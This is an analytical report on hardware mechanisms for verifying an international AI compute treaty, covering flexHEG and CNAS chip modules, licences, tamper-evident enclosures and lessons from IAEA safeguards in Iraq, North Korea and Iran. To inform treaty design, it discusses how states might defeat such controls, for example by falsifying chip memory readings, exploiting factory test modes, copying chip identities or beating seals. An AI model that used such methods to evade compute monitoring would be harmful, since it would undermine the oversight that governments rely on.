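If encryption takes 75 operations per byte and an H100 performs 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, encrypting the 900 gigabytes per second that the H100 can exchange with neighbouring GPUs would take about 3% of its capacity. Encrypting its memory traffic, at 3,000 gigabytes per second, would take about 11%. Dedicated circuits could do the encryption instead, but the greater demand from memory traffic is a good reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure, where its traffic needs less protection.

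The guarantee processor also has to check the chip's arithmetic without being as powerful as the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it enough capacity to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip. If the owner falsified 1,000 operations and the processor repeated a random 1/192 of all operations, it would catch at least one falsified operation with probability 1 − (191/192)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.5%. This assumes the processor reads the chip's true data, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify memory readings that travel through other components.

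Guarantee processors can combine their records to reveal less. Suppose three groups of chips contribute 3 × 10²⁵, 4 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁵ operations to a model. Their processors could add these numbers and sign a single statement that the total was below 10²⁶, without disclosing the total or the model's design.

No device of this kind can observe intentions. Searching a program for security flaws looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. An owner might also combine several permitted models into a larger system outside the monitored chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest setting limits low enough to account for this.

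### Who can change the rules

In the mildest configuration, flexHEG devices only help owners prove claims to others, without enforcing any rules. Owners could also commit their chips to a rule for a fixed period, with no way to withdraw early. In the strictest configuration, the guarantee processor blocks any work that breaks a shared ruleset, so the parties have to decide who may change the rules.

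*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a quorum, under which the device accepts an update only if *k* of *n* authorised parties have signed it. With five states and *k* = 4, three states could not impose a rule on the others, but any two could block an update. They could even block the repair of a security flaw, perhaps because their intelligence agencies were using it.

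To stop owners from ignoring new rules, the processor could shut the chip down unless its firmware is updated every three months. If a dispute led the signatories to stop approving updates, all the chips would stop, including those of states that had done nothing wrong. One remedy is a baseline ruleset that the owner can always fall back on, for example one that allows any work on small clusters. But nobody could force an owner to update this ruleset, so a flaw discovered in it might be permanent.

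### The CNAS module and renewable licences

The 2024 CNAS design is simpler. Every high-performance data-centre AI chip would include a hardened security module that stops the chip from working unless its firmware is valid and up to date. The module could also require an operating licence, which is a signed permission that covers a single chip and that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. In a January 2024 working paper, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described a similar mechanism called "offline licensing".

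A licence that expires is a more reliable off-switch than a command to stop. The owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the command, but blocking a renewal would only make the chip stop sooner. The licence can arrive by any channel, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection, though it does need a trustworthy clock or a count of its own computing cycles. With a cycle count, an owner could save up permitted computing time by leaving chips idle.

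Renewable licences would stop diverted chips only if the regulator knew which renewals to refuse. In the Super Micro case, Company-1 posed as the lawful user of its servers, and a regulator with no other evidence would probably have kept renewing the servers' licences. Making renewal depend on a location check would give the regulator a reason to refuse. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2025*, an account of a policy conference, lists both periodic licence renewal and location verification as proposals.

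The two designs differ mainly in who has to trust them. The CNAS module would mainly serve an American regulator controlling exported chips. FlexHEG adds an independent view of the chip's data, an enclosure around the whole device and shared control of the rules. A rival state would want all three before relying on the results.

CNAS proposes introducing its mechanisms in stages. Exported chips would first get a firmware update with an early form of the licence. Tamper-evident hardware would follow, and later generations of chips would move towards full tamper-proofing. The protection required depends on whether the owner is minimally, covertly or openly adversarial.

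### What the designers claim about states

Petrie and colleagues write that for all parties to trust flexHEG devices, they would have to be open source, auditable and "robust to tampering even from state-level adversaries". Nobody has yet built a device that meets this design requirement. Petrie and colleagues are confident only that "some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", and add that early versions may have to compromise on security and on the sophistication of the rules.

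The 2024 interim report added that more research was needed to find out whether the chips could be made secure enough without reducing their performance for the price too much. Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably compromise the best enclosures now available, but they do not estimate what this would cost per device.

In Dalrymple's more ambitious original concept, the devices would have enforced agreed rules without reporting anything, and no authority would have needed to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues judge key parts of this probably infeasible, at least at first. They expect early devices to need occasional physical inspections, which require a register of owners and locations. Against states, the early enclosures would therefore work much like the inspected seals used in nuclear safeguards.

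An enclosure doesn't have to be unbreakable if cheating brings little advantage. Petrie and colleagues report a simple model in which an agreement is stable under three conditions:

- A state that defects has at most a 75% chance of winning the race that follows.
- The parties think that developing AI without coordination carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe.
- They value winning at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

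In a simplified calculation, these thresholds together make defecting almost exactly break-even. If the existing balance is worth 1 and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0, defecting is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01. Early detection lowers the defector's chance of winning, and if that chance fell to 50%, defecting would be worth only about 0.68. The model's weakness is that a government might value victory at far more than 1.5, especially if it expects a rival to dominate otherwise.

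Enforcement would not bind every state permanently, because a country that can make its own AI chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing chips without enclosures.

### The nearest existing products

Banks already use sealed computers called hardware security modules to protect PINs and payment keys. The US government's FIPS 140 standard grades such modules from level 1 to 4. A level 4 module needs a complete protective envelope that detects penetration from any direction and immediately erases unprotected keys. It also needs protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures. Petrie and Aarne counted four products at this level in April 2025, sold by IBM and a firm called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, but their makers publish little about how the protection works.

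Certification means that a laboratory tested a module against a list of requirements. It does not measure how much a state would have to spend to defeat the module if it could buy hundreds and destroy them while learning how to attack them. It also does not establish that the designer and factory hid nothing in the hardware, which is what a rival government would most want to know.

A level 4 enclosure can also contain insecure software. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, at the University of Cambridge, extracted a key from an IBM 4758, a module certified at level 4 under an earlier version of the standard. They exploited a flaw in IBM's banking software, which the certification did not cover, without breaching the enclosure. The attack required an insider's access and about $1,000 of equipment, and IBM fixed the flaw with a software update. A flexHEG device would run more complicated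 software, because it would have to interpret AI workloads as well as protect keys.

AI chips also produce more heat than a bank's module. The module uses a few tens of watts, while Nvidia's B200 can use up to 1,200. The air holes or coolant pipes that carry this heat away could give an intruder a way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest covering air holes with a metal foam that blocks any straight path, or keeping the coolant in a closed loop that passes its heat through the enclosure wall.

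AI chips also break down often. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions while training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s for 54 days, and attributed 78% of them to hardware. That is roughly one hardware fault a year for every seven chips, or ten a year in a sealed rack of 72. Many faults need only a restart, but some need repairs, and each time a technician opens the enclosure, someone could disguise tampering. Designers could include spare chips so that no one has to open the rack. They could also seal each chip separately, which would limit the damage from a single break-in but require an enclosure designed to fit closely around each chip model.

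Erasing the keys is usually enough to protect a bank, because a thief wants the keys. A state breaking a treaty may want the chip's computing power, which remains after the keys are gone. An enclosure that enforces rules therefore has to disable the chip itself, and the FIPS certificate is no evidence that this would work.

### Hidden flaws and mutual trust

Even a perfect enclosure would not help if its designer had left a secret way in. China's suspicions about Nvidia's H20 showed how hard it is for a company to settle such worries with assurances. The US government would have the same concerns about a device that Chinese engineers had helped design. Petrie and Aarne expect states to help design and manufacture flexHEG devices, and warn that a state could use this role to add subtle weaknesses that only it knew how to exploit.

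Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* reports that most back doors are probably much simpler than a secret circuit. Chips typically have an open mode for the factory and a locked mode for customers, and an adversary who could restore the open mode might bypass the chip's protections. Any audit of a flexHEG device would therefore have to cover its factory settings and test functions as well as its normal operation.

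The guarantee processor could also be used to spy on the owner, because it has to read the sensitive data it checks, possibly including a model's weights. A hidden transmitter or a flaw in its code could expose the data the enclosure was meant to protect. A saboteur could also make the chips fail during a crisis, or introduce small errors that slowed research without an obvious cause. The owner's main protection is that the device would send nothing out unless the owner had reviewed and approved it. Licences could enter through a data diode, a link that can physically carry data in only one direction.

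An open design would let engineers from every state examine the guarantee processor before anyone built it. The processor is small enough that its design could be published without revealing the trade secrets of the AI chip beside it. But publishing the design does not prove that the factory followed it. Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly chosen processors and comparing them with the design. They also propose using reprogrammable chips, whose regular structure might make unexpected changes easier to spot.

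Random sampling works best when many devices have the same alteration. If a factory changed the design for every chip, any chip sampled would contain the change, though the examiner would still have to recognise it. If only 10 chips in 10,000 were altered, destroying and examining 300 would give only a 26% chance of finding at least one. Ten altered chips could not hide a large training run, but one might be enough to steal a valuable model. Sampling is therefore better evidence that a state is complying with a limit than that its secrets are safe. Sampling complete AI chips would also be expensive, at about $9 million for 300 H100s, but a separate guarantee processor should be much cheaper to destroy.

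Joint manufacture could reduce the need to trust any one factory. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting guarantee processors from several manufacturers in the same device and having them run the same instructions. With three processors, the device could follow any two that agreed, so one dishonest maker could not falsify a result. The arrangement would fail if two makers colluded or if all three used the same flawed design. It also gives more parties a chance to sabotage the chip.

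International supervision of the factories would cover only new devices. Petrie and colleagues accept that the first international system would probably rely on chips made without that supervision. Experts from each side would review the design documents and take some components apart, while the parties developed a replacement they could trust more.

### Heim's objections and the proponents' reply

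In his 2024 essay *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*, compute governance researcher Lennart Heim argued that designers should start from a specific policy goal and show why it requires a mechanism on the chip. Like other forms of compute governance, chip mechanisms become less useful if developers can build dangerous models with less computing power. Owners may also find ways around the mechanisms, which do little until enough new chips that include them are in use.

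Petrie and colleagues do not answer Heim by name, but they concede much of this. They say that flexHEG could govern only the most compute-intensive AI development, that the work could take several years, and that simpler methods might make it unnecessary if states trusted each other enough. They argue that governments should start research early because it takes so long. Even partial success could help protect model weights from theft or provide a few trusted machines on which rival states could test models together.

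This is a reasonable case for funding research, but it gives a government little reason to rely on the technology in a treaty. Resistance to tampering by states remains unsolved. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists it among the open challenges, along with protecting owners' privacy and making mechanisms work with different chips and networks.

### Prototypes, money and replacement time

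In 2024 a team was building a flexHEG prototype from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. The prototype was not meant to meet all the security requirements. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, an analysis written in early 2026, reports a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024, the same month that flexHEG projects received about $4 million from two funders. But by early 2026, progress appeared to have stalled and no flexHEG projects were active. Two start-ups were working on related hardware. Tamper Sec was developing add-on physical protection for existing servers, and Earendil a way to destroy hardware instantly when someone tampers with it.

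The $4 million was well short of what the designers thought they needed. Petrie and Aarne outline a $10 million to $100 million programme to produce a tamper-evident enclosure, a trustworthy guarantee processor and the software to check workloads. Their staffing estimates add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. They wanted devices ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres planned for the second half of the decade. No project was active in early 2026, so that target looks unachievable.

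The estimates below assume that a serious effort is under way.

| Goal | Time needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure based on existing methods | 1–3 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| FlexHEG deployed by firmware update or retrofit, if integration is easy | 2–4 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| FlexHEG built into new chips, which then displace old ones in frontier development | 3.7–7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne |
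| Full tamper-proofing, with chips replaced at major data centres | 6–12 years | *Can Hardware Save Us from Software* |

The range of 3.7 to 7.9 years combines two estimates. Adding the hardware to all leading chip designs might take one to four years. After a new generation goes on sale, the previous one stays useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. Retrofitting could be faster, but an owner may find an added part easier to separate from the chip than a built-in one, and someone could divert chips before the part was fitted.

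The replacement estimate depends on how fast the total stock of chips grows. If total computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year and all new chips have the enclosure, the share from chips without it after *t* years is 1/*g*ᵗ, assuming no old chips are retired. Petrie and Aarne cite growth of about 2.3 times a year for Nvidia's chips. At that rate, older chips would provide 19% of the total after two years and 8% after three. If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, their share would be 30% after three years and would take more than six years to fall to 8%.

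A small share could still be a large number of chips. At the faster rate, four million H100s that made up all computing power in one year would make up less than 4% four years later, but they could still do as much work as before. Owners might keep them running for other customers or store them. Someone would have to retrofit, destroy or track those chips before a treaty could rely on enclosures alone.

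## Nuclear safeguards and what they teach about chips

A treaty could still cover chips without enclosures if inspectors kept a register of them, sealed or filmed the rooms that held them, and returned to check. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has monitored nuclear material this way for decades. The IAEA reported to its 2025 General Conference that it had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states in June 2025. It says its staff carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024.

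Proposals for AI treaties often take the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model. Ansari compares a chip registry to nuclear accounting, power monitoring to environmental sampling, and limits on chipmaking machines to limits on enrichment technology. But the agency's best-known failures, in Iraq, North Korea and Iran, happened mostly because inspectors could not go where they needed to or governments stopped cooperating, not because of its equipment.

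### How inspectors check a declaration

Most states without nuclear weapons have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all their nuclear material in peaceful use. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), safeguards in these states aim to detect three things: the diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. For chips, the equivalents would be declared chips that go missing, forbidden work on declared chips, and hidden data centres.

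The state begins by declaring its facilities, their designs and the material in them, and then reports every change. Inspectors compare the buildings with the drawings and the operator's records with the state's reports. They also count, weigh and measure the material. For powders, liquids and gases, they calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (*B* + *X* − *Y*) − *E*,

where *B* is the stock at the beginning of the period, *X* is what arrived or was produced, *Y* is what left, and *E* is the stock measured at the end.

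Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left, but its measured stock is 590 kg. The missing 10 kg could be enough for a bomb. But a 1% uncertainty in measuring the 8,000 kg received would be 80 kg, so the gap might be only a measurement error.

A chip register would not have this problem, because chips are separate items that can be identified individually. If a company bought 10,000 H100s and returned 200 broken ones to Nvidia, it should have exactly 9,800 left.

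Between visits, the agency relies on seals, cameras and unattended sensors. Radiation detectors can record spent fuel leaving a reactor, and monitors on the pipes of an enrichment plant can measure how enriched the uranium gas is. Inspectors also take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with cloth. Laboratories then check the cloth for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium, whose composition can reveal what a plant produced, sometimes years after the work stopped.

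### Goals in kilograms and weeks

The agency plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. The glossary also estimates conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components if it had everything else ready. A paper from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center quotes the agency's principle that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time.

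| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium not in spent fuel | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more), not in spent fuel | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
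| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The first two rows cover what the agency calls unirradiated direct-use material, which a state could use in a weapon without enriching it further or irradiating it in a reactor. The one-month goal means the agency tries to check this material often enough to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month.

An AI treaty would need similar figures. If it limited training runs to 10²⁶ operations, a state would need about 7,900 H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, to reach the limit in a year, or about 96,000 in 30 days. The significant quantity for chips therefore depends on how often inspectors come. The largest data centres would need the most frequent checks because extra chips shorten a training run, whereas extra uranium does not make a first bomb much quicker to build.

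The figure for chips would also need regular revision. The physics that determines how much plutonium a bomb needs does not change, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation required for a dangerous capability halved every year, the figure would fall from 7,900 chips to about 990 after three years.

### Seals, cameras and signatures

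An IAEA seal is meant to show inspectors whether anyone has opened a container, but it does not stop anyone from opening it. The traditional version is a metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire loop. Technicians photograph the unique marks inside each cap before they issue it. On a later visit, an inspector removes the seal, fits a new one and sends the old one to Vienna, where technicians compare its marks with the photographs. Inspectors can check some newer designs on site.

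An electronic seal uses a loop of optical fibre instead of wire. It sends pulses of light through the fibre and records the date and time of any interruption. An inspector can learn from this record whether and when someone opened the container, and the seal can send the record to Vienna between visits.

The agency's modern cameras sit in tamper-evident housings and sign each image with a secret key, much as an AI chip signs a verifier's challenge. Altering an image invalidates its signature, and deleting one leaves a gap in the sequence. Encryption keeps outsiders from viewing the images in transit.

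A valid signature shows that a particular camera took the picture and that nobody changed it afterwards. It cannot show what happened outside the frame, and it does not stop the host from unplugging the camera or withholding the recordings. Signed usage records from an AI chip would have the same weakness if the chip's owner stored them.

The agency can use two devices that are unlikely to fail in the same way, such as a seal and a camera, to monitor material that would be hard to measure again, like spent fuel in a closed cask. A data centre could likewise combine signed location checks with cameras on its loading doors. Someone who had copied a chip's key could fake its replies, but would still have to get the chip past the cameras.

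### What tests of seals found

Roger Johnston led a team that tested security seals at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne National Laboratory. The team counted a seal as defeated if someone could open it and then reseal or replace it without detection. It defeated all 244 designs in its published results with simple methods. One practised person needed less than a minute to defeat the median design, and the tools and supplies cost about $5. Electronic and other expensive seals were not reliably better than cheap ones.

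Some of the designs were in use or under consideration for nuclear safeguards. The attackers did not also have to deceive cameras, accountants and a laboratory in Vienna, so the tests do not show that a state could defeat the IAEA's whole system as easily. But they do show that a manufacturer's claim that a product is tamper-evident is weak evidence until hostile testers have tried to defeat it. The security hardware around AI chips has had little independent testing of this kind.

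Johnston's team also found that most of the attacks had inexpensive remedies. Many of these remedies depended on inspectors knowing how a particular seal was likely to fail and having time to examine it closely. A cheap seal examined by a well-trained inspector could therefore be better than an advanced one that the inspector only glanced at. A chip treaty would need to budget for training and for teams that keep attacking its own seals.

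A conventional seal has to preserve a sign of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to remove it. Johnston proposed seals that instead hold a secret from the start and erase it the moment anyone opens them, so the intruder cannot restore it. An AI chip enclosure that wipes its signing key when opened works on the same principle.

### Checking 300 chips out of 100,000

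The agency checks random samples when a facility has too many items to measure them all. If *d* of *N* items are missing or false, and the inspectors accept a probability β of failing to find any of them, the sample they need is approximately

*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*d*)).

For a 95% chance of finding at least one gap in a register of 100,000 chips, β is 0.05. The table gives the sample size needed for different numbers of missing chips, along with the time those chips would take to perform 10²⁶ operations.

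| Missing chips | Chips to check | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 7,900 | 38 | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 300 | 8 years |
| 100 | 2,950 | 79 years |
| 10 | 25,900 | 790 years |

Sampling is good at detecting when enough chips are missing for a very large training run, though it is poor at detecting the loss of only ten. Ten chips could not exceed the treaty's limit on training in any useful time, but they would matter more if the treaty restricted smaller jobs, such as removing the safeguards from a finished model.

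All these figures assume that nobody can copy a chip's identity. If a chip that is present can respond in place of a missing one, inspectors may check every entry in the register without finding a gap. If they recognise a false identity only one time in ten, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) of revealing that the 1,000 chips are missing, instead of 95%. Inspectors could reduce this risk if they chose chips by their position in the building and handled them directly, rather than accepting signed replies over a network.

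The sample must also be random across the whole country. In a country with 100 data centres of 1,000 chips each, one site might have shipped all its chips abroad. To save on travel, an inspectorate might check 30 chips at each of ten sites. It would still check 300 chips, but it would have only a 10% chance of visiting the empty site.

The glossary's list of ways to hide a diversion would be useful to anyone planning chip inspections. A state might borrow material from another facility while inspectors are present, or replace real fuel assemblies with dummies. Prosecutors say the defendants in the Super Micro case used dummy servers in the same way. Borrowing is harder with chips than with uranium because inspectors could recognize a borrowed chip by its unique identity. A state might also overstate what it has discarded. The owner of 100,000 chips could report 1,000 as broken and keep using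 them elsewhere, so inspectors should ask to see the broken chips before removing them from the register.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1972. Inspectors regularly visited the declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad, and found the declared material in place. After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret weapons programme. Some of the work had taken place in Tuwaitha buildings near the ones inspectors visited. Iraq had also built an undeclared enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad.

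Iraq also planned to misuse its declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel and build a bomb before the agency could respond. The war ended the programme before it could produce one. Inspectors had been visiting about every six months, which gave a determined state time to do a lot of work between visits.

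The equipment and accounts were adequate for the places they covered. The main failure was that inspectors had too little access to other places. The agency had a legal right to request special inspections there, but in practice it concentrated on what states had declared. In 1993 it began a reform, Programme 93+2, to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. According to an IAEA safeguards brochure, 136 states have such a protocol in force.

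An AI treaty that let inspectors into only the declared halls of a data centre would repeat the mistake. Every chip in hall A could pass inspection while the same company trained a banned model next door in hall B. The right to enter neighbouring buildings might be more useful than a better seal on the declared ones.

### North Korea

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, and analysis indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. In 1993, the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), though it suspended that decision.

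A 1994 agreement with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium programme, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitored the freeze with seals, cameras and resident inspectors. The agreement broke down in late 2002, and that December North Korea removed the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009 and conducted a second test the following month.

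The equipment worked in both periods. The samples showed that North Korea's declaration was false, and in 2002 the agency knew immediately that the monitoring had ended. The failure was political. No penalty or offer from other governments persuaded North Korea to restore the freeze before it tested a bomb, and tougher seals would only have taken longer to remove.

Governments had almost four years to respond between North Korea's expulsion of inspectors in 2002 and its first nuclear test. A state that expelled inspectors from data centres holding 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. Evidence that a state is leaving an AI treaty would therefore be useful only if the other parties had already decided how to respond.

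### Iran from 2021 to 2026

Iran accepted unusually thorough monitoring under its 2015 nuclear agreement with six world powers, including checks on the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to abandon its commitments a year later. In February 2021 Iran stopped implementing them altogether, along with its Additional Protocol.

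For a time the agency's cameras kept recording at some of the sites, but Iran held the recordings and would release them only if the US lifted sanctions. It did not hand them over. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other equipment installed under the 2015 agreement. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) states that the agency then lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges and some centrifuge parts, and will not be able to restore it.

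Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record of where something is and what has happened to it. Inspectors lose it when they lose track of material after a long period without oversight (Al-Monitor, 2026). By June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency knew of more than 20,000 centrifuges installed at Iran's declared plants. It could not tell how many others Iran had made since 2021, and Iran could install those in a plant that inspectors had never seen.

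The agency still had access to Iran's declared enrichment plants shortly before the strikes of June 2025, and it confirmed then that all of the country's enrichment activities remained under safeguards, as the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* notes. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for cooperating poorly over undeclared material and sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

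When the strikes began, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which the agency had verified 432.9 kg. At 60%, the total would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the agency reminded Iran that the agency's timeliness goal for such material was one month. A check was therefore already overdue.

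Inspectors regained some access that autumn to facilities the bombs had not hit. In September Iran and the agency signed an agreement in Cairo on inspection procedures, but Iran terminated it on 20 November. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report dated 4 June, describes satellite images from February 2026 that showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. The report also records that verification stopped after the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February.

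According to the June report, the agency cannot verify the size of Iran's uranium stockpile, its number of centrifuges or whether enrichment has stopped. The EU said that month that the agency could not draw any conclusion for 2025 about the declared material at several Iranian facilities. The Jerusalem Post reported that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the board in September that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's enriched uranium more than a year earlier.

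The agency sent its latest report to member states on 13 November 2026. Its main new concern is an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had planned their first visit for 13 June, the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

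Since the war of 2026 began, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant, in June and September. In November, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it would not discuss further monitoring while the US president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). Iran also raised concerns about the confidentiality of inspection data, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

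Inspectors lost access in Iran because of a political dispute, not because their cameras broke down. After the United States left the 2015 agreement, Iran withheld the cameras' recordings and later removed the cameras. Military attacks then drove the inspectors out and damaged the buildings where they had last seen the nuclear material.

A chip treaty could face both problems. A register of data centres would also be a list of targets, so a government that feared an attack might refuse to give exact locations. A signal-delay check that showed only which country a chip was in would be easier to accept, but it would give inspectors less information.

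Inspectors could partly recover from a gap in chip monitoring. After a month without access, they could challenge every chip again to learn which ones were still there, but they could find out what the chips had done in the meantime only if reliable usage records survived. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s could perform about 10²⁵ operations, enough to reach the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

### Where the comparison holds

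Ansari notes that nuclear material and AI chips both have civilian and military uses, require large investments, can be counted, and come from a small number of suppliers. Ansari also cites Baker's view that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems of AI verification would shrink to a level that nuclear arms control has handled.

Many of the methods need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They argue that more access can often replace technical mechanisms that do not exist yet. Their plan starts from the chips and the factories that make them, and does not depend on discovering secret sites. Iran's case supports this approach, because once the agency could no longer see the centrifuge workshops, it could not say how many centrifuges might be in a hidden plant.

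Early declarations would also help. Under the agency's current rule, modified Code 3.1, a state must submit design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. The original rule normally required this information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran stopped applying the current rule in 2021. An AI treaty could require states to declare large data centres when they approve construction, so inspectors could see the building before anyone installed chips.

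### Where it breaks

The International Atomic Energy Agency visits about 1,300 places in a year, while AI chips number in the millions. Two people can lift a server containing eight chips into a van. Chips also give off no radiation, so border guards cannot detect them with the passive radiation detectors they use for nuclear material.

Private companies own most of the chips and often rent them to other companies. The IAEA also inspects privately owned reactors, but a reactor holds little confidential information compared with a data centre where dozens of customers run private work. Governments would have to sign the treaty on behalf of firms that might resist cameras and unannounced visits. Customers might move their work to a country that had not signed.

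The lack of residue is harder to remedy. In North Korea, inspectors could test a declaration about past work by collecting traces of it, but a finished computation leaves nothing comparable on the chip. Ansari's comparison of power monitoring with environmental sampling is weak because a power meter has to be working while the computation runs. If inspectors arrive a month late, they depend on records that the owner could have falsified or erased.

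The product is also different. Inspectors who find diverted uranium can measure it and put it back under seal. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy to many places, so inspectors who find one copy learn little about how many others exist. Ansari counts this among the main limits of the comparison.

Another difference is that comprehensive safeguards apply to states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to an AI treaty, have only voluntary agreements, under which the agency chooses facilities to inspect from a list the state provides. The agency's routine work is therefore a poor precedent for full inspections of either country. American and Soviet arms-control inspections are a closer precedent because each side inspected the other.

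Nuclear safeguards took decades to develop, and Ansari points out that AI is advancing too quickly for its safeguards to take as long. The IAEA also says its funding has not kept up with demand. But its checks under Iran's 2015 agreement and Additional Protocol would cost an estimated €10.4 million a year, roughly the price of a few hundred H100s. Countries that spend billions on chips should therefore be able to afford an AI inspectorate.

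### Tamper evidence or absolute security

Ansari's case for tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof hardware depends on the number of chips a state would have to attack. A state can probably open any one chip, but it would have to open thousands to gain much. If each attack risks leaving a trace, the chance of discovery grows with the number of chips attacked. Inspectors could find evidence by examining chips, cutting samples open under a microscope, or noticing contradictions in the register.

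The IAEA's glossary likewise says that absolute assurance is impossible and that the agency aims for credible assurance, with the risk of early detection as a deterrent. Tamper evidence is also easier to test than tamper resistance, because nobody can test a device's resistance to every attack a state might invent. To test tamper evidence, a laboratory can give inspectors a mixture of opened and unopened devices and measure how many they identify correctly.

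The first objection to this standard is that evidence of tampering is useful only if someone finds it before the violation has done its damage. With annual visits, inspectors might discover a broken seal 11 months after 100,000 chips had finished a banned run, when the model was already in use or copied abroad. Electronic seals that report immediately would help, but a state could interrupt their connection and blame a technical fault. The treaty would then need to let inspectors visit within days of any interruption.

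Safeguards also require access, which inspectors lacked in Iraq and later lost in North Korea and Iran. A seal provides no evidence if inspectors cannot examine it. A chip that shuts down when its licence expires would still have some effect after inspectors left, which is the best argument for continuing to work on tamper-resistant enclosures.

Johnston's results suggest that designers are often too confident about what inspectors will notice. Some attacks, such as those that extracted keys from server processors using only software, may leave no trace. A state would need only one such attack to cheat and still pass every inspection.

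Despite these objections, absolute security is not a practical alternative, because nobody has built hardware that is known to withstand attack by a state. Tamper evidence is the better basis for a treaty whose members accept frequent, short-notice inspections and have agreed in advance how to respond to a broken seal. The time between inspections should be shorter than a banned run would take. For a limit of 10²⁶ operations, inspectors would need to visit a site with 100,000 H100s at least once a month. They could leave about nine months between visits to a site with 10,000 if they were sure that its chips were not working with others elsewhere.

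## Finding chips that report nothing

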